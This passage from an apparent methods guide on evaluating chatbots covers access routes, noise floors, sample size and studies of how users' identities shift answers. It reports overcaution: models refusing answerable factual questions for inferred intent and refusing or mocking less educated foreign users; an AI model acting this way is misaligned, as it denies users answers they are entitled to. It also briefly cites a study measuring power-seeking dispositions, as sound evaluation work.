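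Even if Anthropic is right, the API figure would still have some use. Other organisations build their own services on Claude through the API, and a voter who uses one of those may get answers without the app's safeguards. But it would be wrong to report the figure as what people see on Claude's own website.

### Real users' accounts

A field evaluation includes users' real memories, preferences and app settings, which the other two routes leave out. Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, divided evenly between Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The participants logged in, opened a new chat for each of the 13 prompts, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies the user might like. The other four were benchmark questions on medicine and ethics.

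Recommendations of Patagonia, the clothing company, fell from 91% to 37%, similar to Tesla's drop from 93% to 35%. Answers varied more in people's accounts for all nine recommendation prompts. On one of the medical questions, each of the four possible answers went to at least one user. The researchers had picked benchmark questions on which the models already gave inconsistent answers through the API, so this is weak evidence of how often users get different answers to an ordinary exam question.

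They read these results as the effect of personalisation, but the switch from the API to the app is a confound. To see how much this leaves open, let *S*(API) be the share of stateless API answers that recommend Tesla, *S*(blank) the share in the app from an account with no history, and *S*(real) the share in people's own accounts. Then

*S*(real) − *S*(API) = [*S*(real) − *S*(blank)] + [*S*(blank) − *S*(API)]

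The first bracket is the effect of the user's history and preferences, and the second is the effect of the app itself. The study measured only the total, a drop of 58 points. Personalisation would explain nearly all of that drop if a blank account had recommended Tesla 90% of the time, whereas the app would explain nearly all of it if the figure had been 40%.

In their 2026 comparison, Wang, Baumann and colleagues found a gap with personalisation switched off, so the second bracket isn't zero in general. But their result can't be used as the missing number, because they tested newer models, mostly on questions with a right answer, and a list of companies a user might like leaves much more room for variation. It would therefore be wrong to subtract their 3.4 points from the 58 and call the rest personalisation.

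Some evidence does favour personalisation. Wang, Ho and Koyejo added invented user descriptions to API requests, which made the recommendations more varied even though no app was involved. In their benchmark test with ten simulated users, also through the API, Gemini's score for every simulated user was below all of its stateless scores. When GPT-4o mini received a past conversation first, 23% of the benchmark questions got at least one answer that had not come up in ten stateless runs.

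The accounts in the study weren't quite in their usual state either. The researchers told ChatGPT users in the survey to make sure memory was on and invited them to fill in their standing preferences. Both steps probably made the answers more personal than usual. Many of those who dropped out did so because they were reluctant to create or log into a chatbot account, so the people who remained may have been heavier users with more stored about them. In a sample of shared conversations that the researchers checked, 4 of the 32 usable ones contained earlier messages, although the instructions were to start a new chat each time.

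A better design would have each participant ask the same question twice, once in an ordinary chat and once in a temporary chat that doesn't use memory, in random order. Both answers would come from the same app and subscription at about the same time, so the average difference between them would estimate the first bracket. Comparing the temporary chats with API runs would estimate the second. The researcher should first check that a temporary chat ignores both stored memory and standing preferences, for example by asking it for the user's name.

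### Free and paid accounts

A user's subscription tier is part of the access route because it can determine which model answers. A result from a paid account may therefore not hold for free users.

We can learn little about free accounts from the studies of the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro, and Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT Plus, all paid plans. Wang, Ho and Koyejo asked ChatGPT users which tier they had, but sent everyone to a link that selected GPT-4o mini. Holding the model constant is sensible if the aim is to study memory, but it removes one of the main ways in which free and paying users' answers could differ.

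To compare access tiers, Scherr sent questions on 11 health topics to GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-chat and GPT-5.2-thinking. The more advanced models gave answers that were longer and more readable but colder, and an automatic classifier scored them as more biased. However, he sent all the questions through the API with his own system prompt, which asked for self-help strategies and three website recommendations. GPT-4o had also left the free tier on 13 February 2026, three weeks before he collected the answers. The results therefore compare three models under one set of instructions, and don't show what free and paying users received at the time.

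To compare free and paid tiers, a researcher should ask the same questions from both kinds of account in the app itself, at the same time and with the same settings. She should use each account's default model, since the default is part of what the tier provides, and record the model's name with every answer where the app shows it, in case the model changes when an account reaches its usage limit. To find out why the tiers differ, she can then select the same model in both, where the app allows it, and see how much of the difference remains.

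### Matching the route to the estimand

The right route for a *fixed-context score* is the one the context describes. The hospital with its own system prompt should test through the API, because its patients' questions will arrive that way too. A regulator who wants to know what a new user of ChatGPT sees should open new accounts in the app. API results can replace results from those accounts only if someone has shown that the two agree for that model and kind of question.

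Real users' accounts are the natural choice for estimating a *population average*, but the participants still have to resemble the users the researcher wants to describe. A sample with equal numbers from four demographic groups is useful for comparing the groups, but it must be reweighted to describe all users. The researcher also needs to know what people ask, and outsiders depend on the companies to publish this because they hold the best data. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from a single week, and about 0.51% of the American ones were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The right weight for election questions can evidently change tenfold within weeks.

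If field evaluation is too expensive, a reasonable compromise is to set up accounts with a few typical histories. The researcher can control what each account has stored and use it to ask hundreds of questions. These accounts won't capture the variety of real histories, so she should describe the result as an average over the accounts she chose.

The API is usually the best place to start when measuring the effect of one factor, such as the user's name, because the researcher can hold everything else constant and run the many repeats needed to detect a small effect. But the route can change the size of an effect, as it did for the improvement from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5. The researcher should therefore repeat part of the experiment in the app, testing every version of the factor on both routes. Suppose changing the name shifts the answers by 6 points through the API. If the shift in the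 app is also about 6 points, the API result probably carries over, even if scores are lower in the app. If the shift in the app is 1 point or 15, the API result applies only to the API.

This check needs a large enough sample. With 50 questions asked once per name on each route, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 10 points, so finding "no significant difference" between the routes would be very weak evidence that they give the same results.

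## Repeats, controls and sample size

If a researcher changes the name in the weight-loss question and gets a different answer, the name may not be the cause, because chatbots often answer the same question differently. She first needs to know the *noise floor*, which is how much answers differ when she repeats the same question under the same conditions.

A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary a lot between runs, even under similar conditions. For *Stochastic lies*, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) had four people ask Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat the same 28 questions about Russian disinformation. They did this in October 2023, from the same university network at around the same time, and started a new chat for every question. The researchers graded the answers against facts that experts had agreed on, then compared the four runs of each chatbot in pairs. The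 grades differed on 3% of questions in the most similar pair and 53% in the least similar, which was two runs of Bing Chat. One run of Bard denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, and another called it a realistic possibility. These chatbots have changed a lot since then, but a single run still can't show how much the answers vary. If the researchers had asked each question once, they would have reported just one of each chatbot's four sets of grades as its accuracy.

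### Why the same question gets different answers

The random choice of words is usually the main reason a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this randomness, but in practice the answers still vary.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number, it may get 0 instead of 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. The probabilities of the next token therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and everything after it can then change too.

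For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. Outsiders can't make this change to ChatGPT or Claude. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of processors can also change the answers at temperature zero.

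Even if temperature zero did remove the variation, it would be a bad way to reduce noise in most studies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from one third to 100%, depending on the question. Its average score is 67% at temperature 1. At temperature zero, it always gives the more probable answer, so its score rises to 75%. The researcher would have less random variation but a wrong estimate of how the model behaves at its usual temperature. The differences between questions would also grow, because the model would get each question either always right or always wrong.

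Web search and model updates make answers vary over time, as with the ChatGPT-5 results that reversed between August and October. Answers may also vary when an unchanged model moves to another server. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether further training makes models behave worse, and found that an unchanged model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server sessions.

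### Comparing a condition with itself

Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2013) used a good method for measuring the noise floor in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, a study of how much Google tailored its results to each user. They paid 200 people to run 80 searches from their own Google accounts, through the researchers' server. The server repeated each search at the same time from two new accounts with almost no history. Any difference between the two new accounts' results had to be noise, such as an experiment that Google was running on some users. People's own results differed from the new accounts' results more often than the new accounts' results differed from each other. The excess, 11.7% of results on average, was the researchers' estimate of personalisation. It is probably too low, because their set-up switched off some of Google's personalisation.

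They then created sets of accounts that differed in one feature, and each set included a duplicate. To test gender, for example, they used one male account, one marked "other" and two female ones. All the accounts ran each search at the same moment, from neighbouring network addresses, and connected to the same Google address. They waited 11 minutes between searches because a search could affect later results for about ten minutes. For example, a search from Boston for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters also returned results about Hawaii when it followed a search for "hawaii". Age, gender and browsing history made no difference beyond the noise floor, but location and being logged in did.

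Running supposedly identical set-ups side by side can also expose mistakes. Nine of the 22 machines the team rented in a Virginia data centre received links to British websites, probably because Google had the wrong location for the machines.

The same method works for chatbots:

1. Before the study, run one condition against itself. The two copies should differ in every incidental way that the real conditions will, for instance by using separate accounts. If both copies run from one account in the same minute, the noise floor will be too low for a study that compares accounts.
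2. Query all conditions at the same time, so that a model update or a change in search results affects them equally.
3. Randomise the order of the questions, and which account or machine handles which condition. Wang, Baumann and colleagues rotated their five trials across several accounts, so that no single account produced all the results for a system.
4. Keep a duplicate condition running throughout the study, and count only differences beyond the noise floor as effects.

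This test can't show whether adding any text at all would have changed the answers, so studies of personas also need placebo cues.

Chatbot answers are rarely identical word for word, so the researcher has to compare something she can score, such as whether each answer is correct. Let *p*(A) and *p*(B) be the chances of a correct answer to one question under conditions A and B. Two answers from A disagree with probability 2*p*(A)[1 − *p*(A)], and likewise for B. One answer from each disagrees with probability *p*(A)[1 − *p*(B)] + *p*(B)[1 − *p*(A)]. Subtracting the average of the two same-condition rates from this leaves

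excess disagreement = [*p*(A) − *p*(B)]²

A shift of 10 points on every question therefore adds only 1 point of disagreement, which is easy to miss. Comparing average scores detects such a shift much better. But if a persona raises the score by 10 points on half the questions and lowers it by 10 on the other half, the averages are equal and only the disagreement rate shows the change, so a careful study would look at both measures.

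A same-against-same test also checks the study's statistics. Kaplan tested 40 versions of two models, which differed in training or settings, asking each version every question twice and comparing the two samples. On questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than it needs, the samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the 5% expected by chance. If it had excluded zero in 10, the intervals would have been too narrow, and "significant" results elsewhere in the study would have been suspect.

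### Separating random variation from differences between questions

Test-retest agreement, *R*, shows how much of the variation is random. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly with probability *p*. Two runs agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer to that question is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over all the questions gives

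within-question variance = (1 − *R*) / 2

With 80% accuracy and *R* = 0.95, close to the average for chatbot apps, the variance among repeated answers to the same question averages 0.025. The total variance of one answer to a randomly chosen question is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The other 0.135, about 84% of the total, comes from differences between questions, because the chatbot gets some nearly always right and others nearly always wrong.

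Repeating a question reduces only the variance between answers to that same question, which is 0.025 of the total 0.16. Asking each question five times therefore lowers the variance of its average score by an eighth, from 0.16 to 0.14. Asking five times as many questions once each would reduce the variance of the overall average by four fifths.

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts *prediction noise* and *data noise*. He warns that a common shortcut, running the same test several times and using the spread of the total scores as the margin of error, captures only prediction noise. In his example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both would give the same answers every time. Repeating the test would suggest that the second model is reliably better, but a different set of 100 equally good questions could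 easily reverse the order. The shortcut is fine if the researcher cares only about those exact questions.

Data noise shrinks a great deal when both conditions use the same questions, because a hard question is usually hard in both. The remaining data noise comes from the effect being larger on some questions than on others. Sida Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, after results were paired by question, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. Repeats therefore help much more with pairing than without it. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the researcher compares only their overall scores. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and pairing with enough repeats lowers it to 2 to 4.

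### How many questions a study needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% when she adds a persona cue. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% *power*, meaning that the study would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. Miller gives the number of questions for a study that uses the same questions in both conditions:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²(A)/*K* + *σ*²(B)/*K*) / *δ*²

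Here *δ* is the fall to detect, 0.03. *σ*²(A) and *σ*²(B) are the within-question variances in the two conditions, *K* is the number of repeats per question, and *ω*² is the variance of the effect across questions. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. If each condition has its own questions, the two between-question variances replace *ω*².

| Design | Questions per condition | Answers per condition |
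|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 2,940 | 2,940 |
| Different questions, five answers each | 2,590 | 12,950 |
| Same questions, five answers each, equal effect on every question | 87 | 435 |
| Same questions, five answers each, effect varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 175 | 875 |

The first row uses the total variances, 0.16 at 80% accuracy and 0.177 at 77%, so *n* is 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009. That row also applies to a study of a single question that the chatbot gets right 80% of the time, because every answer is then an independent draw. The other rows assume *R* is 0.95 in both conditions. If the random share of the variance stays constant instead, the second row falls to about 2,570. All four rows assume the researcher draws her questions independently from a larger pool.

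A real study would need more than 87 questions. The effect can't be equal on every question, because the chatbot can't do worse on a question it always gets wrong. Even if accuracy fell equally on every question, the answers in the second condition would be less consistent, with an *R* of about 0.92, and the study would need about 117 questions.

The figure of 175 can also be too low, depending on how the cue lowers accuracy. If it turns 3% of the questions from always right to always wrong and leaves the rest unchanged, the researcher needs about 340 questions. If it turns 5% from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, she needs about 690. A pilot can show which case is closer to the truth, because *ω*² + *δ*² equals the average rate of disagreement between answers from different conditions minus the average rate between answers under the same condition. If those rates are 6% and 5%,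 *ω* is close to 0.1. The pilot has to be fairly large, because noise can easily hide a one-point difference.

If questions are easy to write, asking more of them takes fewer answers than repeating each one. If the effect varies by 0.1, about 523 questions with one answer each could replace 175 questions with five answers each, which is 40% fewer answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found something similar when estimating average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. For the same number of queries, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that added questions first and then new wordings. A study still needs some repeats to measure its noise floor, and it needs more when good questions are scarce, such as when a lawyer or doctor has to check each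 answer.

The same calculation helps interpret results that show no difference. Kaplan reports the smallest change that each comparison could have detected with 80% power, which is 2.8 standard errors. Halving that change takes four times as many questions. For comparisons that show no difference, he also gives the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. A researcher who finds no effect of the user's name has learned something useful if any effect is probably smaller than 2 points, but almost nothing if it could be as large as 15.

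### Varying two things at once

A *crossed design* tests every combination of the factors. It is needed to detect an interaction, and it also saves money. In a crossed study of names and conversation history, every answer helps estimate both effects, so adding the second factor costs little if the researcher wants only the average effect of each.

An interaction is the difference between two gaps, such as the gap between men's and women's names with the message about skipped lunches and the same gap without it. This difference has twice the standard error of the two gaps' average, so estimating it as precisely as the average takes four times as many answers. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many. Many studies of names or dialects are therefore large enough to find an average effect but too small to show whether it depends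 on the conversation.

### A million prompts from ten templates

A million prompts made by combining 10 sentence templates, 1,000 names and 100 occupations are not a million independent observations. If one template happens to bring out a difference in answers between men's and women's names, it will do so in about 100,000 prompts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true effect of gender varies between templates with a standard deviation of 4 points. Ten templates then give a standard error of 4/√10, or about 1.3 points, however many names and occupations the researcher adds. If she treats the million answers as independent, and 80% of them are correct, she will calculate a standard error of 0.08 points, which is about 16 times too small.

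Real tests have the same problem. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, was three times as large once he allowed for questions sharing a passage. A test with about a ninth as many questions, all independent, would have the same standard error. Kaplan's study asked each of 30 questions about self-interest in six wordings, and he counted 30 observations, not 180. To calculate confidence intervals, he repeatedly drew 30 questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's six wordings together, and measured how much the result changed. This method also works for templates, although ten is a small number to draw from.

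The names themselves are also a sample. A *mixed model* is a regression that estimates several such sources of variation at once. For an experiment on gendered names, a simple one is

*Y* = *μ* + *βx* + *a*(question) + *b*(question)*x* + *g*(name) + *ε*

*Y* is the score of one answer, *μ* is the average for men's names, and *x* is 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's. The effect of interest is *β*. The term *a* allows some questions to be harder, *b* allows the effect to differ between questions, and *g* allows each name to differ from others of the same gender, perhaps because it also suggests age or class. Random variation between repeats is *ε*. With *Q* questions, *C* names per gender and *K* repeats of every combination, the variance of the estimated effect is

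Var(*b*)/*Q* + 2Var(*g*)/*C* + 2Var(*ε*)/(*QCK*)

Adding questions or repeats doesn't reduce the middle term, which comes from differences between names. If names of the same gender differ with a standard deviation of 2 points and the study uses two names per gender, the standard error of the difference between genders can't fall below 2 points, even with millions of answers. With 20 names per gender, the limit is about 0.6 points.

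Leaving out a term narrows the claim a study can support. Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared the API and the app on each benchmark using a model in which questions could differ in difficulty but not in the size of the gap between the API and the app. This suited their aim of measuring the gap on a fixed set of questions. A claim about similar questions would also need the term *b*, and some of the 42 significant differences might then no longer be significant.

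Messing counts the wording of the prompt and the choice of model that grades the answers as sources of error. In his tests on safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included these sources. In simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because the intervals shrank while the error from wording and grading stayed the same. He recommends a small pilot to find the largest source of variation before spending the rest of the budget.

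The results of such a pilot depend on what the researcher varies. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms and ran each condition 50 times. The assigned persona explained 92% of the variance in the models' questionnaire answers. Only about 7% came from random variation between runs and anything else the analysis left out. But the personas were very different, with average scores of 1 and 29 on a 36-point scale. In a study of a subtle cue, such as a user's first name, the random share would be much larger even if the answers varied no more between runs.

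### Many comparisons

A study that compares 20 personas with a neutral user on 10 topics makes 200 comparisons. At the 5% level, about 10 of them will look significant even if no persona has any effect, so researchers who highlight the most striking few will probably be reporting chance differences.

The strictest common remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 63 tests, each result would need a *p*-value below 0.0008, and a study would need about 2.2 times as many questions to keep its power. Wang, Baumann and colleagues used a milder method, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, on their 63 combinations of system and benchmark. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank / 63, and counts that result and all those with smaller *p*-values as significant. On average, no more than about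 5% of the results it accepts should be false alarms. This is usually a sensible choice for a survey of many personas, where a few false alarms do little harm. The Bonferroni correction is safer if a single result could lead a regulator to act against a company. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, handles pairing, grouped questions and corrections for many tests, so small teams don't have to program them.

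Effects picked out for being large also tend to be overestimates, which corrections can't fully fix. Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run, chose two that had shown the clearest changes, and measured both again with new questions. Training on harmful medical advice had lowered the score for self-interest by about 18 points in the first run, but lowered it by 12 on the new questions. A researcher who finds one striking persona among twenty should also retest it with new questions, and plan the follow-up for a smaller effect than she first saw.

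## How far answers shift with who seems to be asking

A researcher has to guess the size of the effect in advance to work out how many questions a persona study needs. Published estimates of how much the user's identity matters range from no detectable effect to a model losing more than half of its correct answers. They differ mainly because some studies scored facts and others scored advice or recommendations. Some studies also stated the identity while others only hinted at it, and the models they tested differ in age.

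### Facts

Akpinar and colleagues put a one-sentence description of the user in front of factual questions and checked whether the answers were still right. Some descriptions suited the question, such as a trainee in chronobiology (the study of biological rhythms) asking where a pioneer of that field studied medicine. They drew others at random from a public collection, so the same question might seem to come from an aspiring shipbroker. They tested six models through an API on five sets of 439 to 993 questions each. The table shows how much a random description changed the accuracy of four of the models, in percentage points.

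| Question set | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | −22.1 | −9.0 | −4.3 | −3.3 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −27.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | −7.1 | −0.1 | −2.4 | −1.8 |
| Statements about tables (TabFact) | +1.2 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Expert-level science (GPQA) | −3.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −2.3 |

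Claude 3 Sonnet dates from early 2024, so its column is now only of historical interest. The other three models' scores changed by less than 2.5 points on four of the sets but fell by 3 to 9 points on the biomedical one. The two models left out of the table, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.2, lost 8 or 9 points on the biomedical set and at most about 3 on the others.

Describing the user in a way that suited the question raised accuracy on biomedical questions in five of the six models, by 1 to 7 points. This can mislead anyone comparing occupations. If nurses get better answers than shipbrokers to medical questions, the reason may be that the questions fit a nurse, and the gap could reverse on questions about shipping.

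Much of the loss came from models declining to answer. Akpinar and colleagues sorted 2,000 cases in which only one of the two answers, with or without a random description, was right. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something, often after answering correctly without the description. In 229, it held back the answer because of what it inferred about the user's intentions. When a safecracker asked which European country's parliament is called the Vouli, the reply refused to help with safecracking. (The answer is Greece.)

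These estimates may be too low for some chatbots because the researchers gave every model a system prompt telling it to be an objective question-answering assistant. In a preliminary test on SimpleQA, random descriptions shifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% of its starting value without that instruction and by 0.3% with it.

On SimpleQA, descriptions of the user's attitude to evidence lowered accuracy more than random descriptions did in all three Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 31.5% of the questions right with no description, 16.0% when the user was described as sceptical and 14.5% when the user was described as credulous. Oddly, these opposite traits lowered accuracy by similar amounts. One possible reason is that both made the model more reluctant to commit to an answer, since refusals count as failures in these figures.

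### Refusals to less educated and foreign users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) used longer and blunter cues, putting a short autobiography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about school science (the SciQ test) or common misconceptions. One user, Jimmy from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'". Another, Alexei, comes from a Russian village and writes broken English.

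Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no autobiography. GPT-4 refused almost no questions from any user, and Llama 3 8B refused about 2% in both cases. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. Claude also refused to tell a less educated Russian user which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat, though it answered this science test question correctly when there was no autobiography.

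The cleanest part of the study is a set of four autobiographies with very similar wording and the same hobbies, which differ only in education and country. These are Claude 3 Opus's scores on the science questions:

| | American | Iranian |
|---|---|---|
| More educated | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Less educated | 91.7% | 69.3% |

Less education lowered scores by 2.4 points for the American user and 25.5 points for the Iranian user. Among educated users, being Iranian made no real difference. A study of educated users that varied only their country would have missed nearly all of this effect.

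The same four autobiographies had no significant effect on GPT-4, although another set lowered its science score by 2 to 3 points for less educated users from every country tested. Llama 3's science score was 88.7% with no autobiography and between 66% and 77% with any of the four, and the educated American's autobiography produced the second-lowest score. The added text itself, whoever it described, seems to have lowered this small model's accuracy, so comparing scores with and without an autobiography overstates the effect of identity. It is better to compare scores between two autobiographies.

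Newer models replaced all three long ago, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented users are partly caricatures. The result still matters as a warning about combinations of cues, but its numbers don't apply to any current chatbot.

### Advice

Because few people introduce themselves the way Jimmy does, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations as the cue to who was asking. They took 8,011 chats between 1,396 people and various chatbots from a collection that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. They added a new question to the end of each chat, about a symptom, a legal right, a government benefit, a politically charged fact or a starting salary, and gave the result to two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. For yes-or-no questions, they measured the probability that the model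 would answer "Yes", which avoids the noise from drawing words at random.

The researchers measured sensitivity to identity as the share of questions whose answers showed a statistically significant difference between groups, and both models were sensitive by this measure. Llama 3 answered just under half of the medical questions differently for Black and white users. In some areas, answers to more than half of the questions differed by ethnicity or gender.

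The average differences were small, though. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. For the yes-or-no questions, judging by the scale of the charts, a user's ethnicity or gender changed the odds of a given kind of answer by a factor of at most about 1.1. That would raise a 50% chance of being told to see a doctor to about 52%. With thousands of conversations per question, a regression can detect shifts too small for any individual user to notice, so finding differences on half the questions does not mean that half the advice changed.

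The choice of questions also raised the first figure. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues started with a larger pool and kept the questions each model was least certain about. That is a sensible way to find effects, but it makes the share of sensitive questions a poor estimate for medical or legal questions in general.

Some of the patterns would matter even at this size if they held across millions of users. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although the rules didn't depend on gender. Older users were less likely than younger users with the same symptom to get advice to see a doctor. The two models' biases mostly ran in the same direction on medical questions (correlation 0.68) but in opposite directions on legal ones (−0.52). Researchers shouldn't assume, then, that a bias in one model will have the same direction in another.

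The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The conversations differ in topic as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the comparison by ethnicity is partly a comparison by region. The study shows that a past conversation as a whole can slightly shift later advice, but not that the way people talk is the reason.

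In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), the user instead states a sex, ethnicity or migrant status and asks what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus about jobs in five fields, 30 times for each combination. Of 400 comparisons between two identities, 111 showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. The suggested salaries tended to be higher for expatriates and lower for refugees, and in some cases were substantially lower for women than for men.

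The researchers then combined the identities that had received the highest figures into one persona and those that had received the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. Because this pair is deliberately extreme, the result shows how far stated cues can add up, rather than what a typical user would experience.

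The share of significant comparisons depends partly on the number of repeats, so it doesn't measure effect size. With 300 repeats instead of 30, more of the 400 comparisons would have been significant even if the salaries had stayed the same. Every comparison also used only one wording of the question. The word "expatriate" may suggest a professional with international experience, which a model could treat as a reason for a higher offer.

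The same team found almost no effect of identity on the academic test MMLU, with only 2 of 720 comparisons significant after correction. But the prompt in that test told the *model* that it was female or Hispanic, so the result is little evidence of how models treat users. When users stated their sex and asked whether their answer to a question was right, there were several significant differences. In all of them, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, including wrong ones.

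### Recommendations

A request for suggestions has no single right answer, so the user's identity can affect the response more. Kantharuban and colleagues sent about 120,000 requests for universities or neighbourhoods to seven models from 2024. The imaginary users were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and revealed their race by stating it, by mentioning something associated with the group, or through dialect. The researchers looked up the racial makeup of each recommended place and calculated the average share of people of the user's race.

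After each list, the researchers asked the model whether the user's race had influenced it. The models almost always acknowledged an influence when a non-white user had stated their race, but rarely when the user had only hinted at it. The table gives the average Black share of the places recommended to Black users, as a range across the seven models.

| | No identity given | Model denied that race mattered | Model acknowledged that race mattered |
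|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 7–11% | 8–11% | 22–37% |
| Neighbourhoods | 7–13% | 11–18% | 24–55% |

The last two columns correspond only roughly to hinted and stated race. The model wrote its reply after producing the list, so a list that leaned heavily towards one group was probably more likely to draw an acknowledgement. Still, stating a race changed the make-up of the list by tens of percentage points, while hints changed it by a few points at most. Dialect alone had minimal effects.

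White users got lists of much the same places whether or not they revealed their race, because the lists for users with no stated identity already suited them. This is another reason not to treat a query without a persona as neutral.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) tested newer models' product recommendations in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*. They posed as ten different buyers, including an American solo founder, a procurement executive at a large company and a small-business owner in London, and asked questions such as which customer-management software is best. They ran each combination of buyer and question ten times on GPT-5.4 mini, at low and high reasoning effort, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

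They measured similarity with the *Jaccard index*, the number of brands that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no brands in common.

| | Same buyer, different runs | Different buyers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

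If every list had ten brands, an index of 0.42 would mean that two lists shared about six brands, and 0.22 would mean they shared between three and four. Changing the buyer therefore replaced about two more of Claude's ten brands than ordinary variation would, and between one and two more of GPT-5.4 mini's. The real gap may be a little larger, because the lists compared within one buyer each came from five runs, while those compared between buyers each came from ten.

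The best-known brands mostly stayed on the lists, while mid-sized brands changed most. Jack and colleagues reported up to 75% turnover in mid-sized brands between buyers. That figure includes turnover between runs for the same buyer, which was about 50% to 58% across all brands, so it doesn't isolate the persona's effect.

Many of these changes may also be useful. A solo founder and a multinational need different software, and a German finance manager needs a product that handles German taxes. The researchers work for a company, Unusual, and draw marketing advice from the results, so an independent replication would be welcome. The study's cues also combine job, company size and country, so it tests how much lists can change rather than whether they are biased.

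### Studies that found small effects

OpenAI researchers tested a much weaker cue, the user's first name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) generated new answers to the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations as if the user had a typically male or female name, or a name associated with one of four races. GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs, without being shown which name had produced which.

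For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged whether it would be a harmful stereotype to give one to a woman and the other to a man. Stereotyped pairs can occur by chance, for example if the model suggests nursing to half of all users whatever their names. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype. The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on random chats. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% and every later model stayed below 1%. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality by gender or race.

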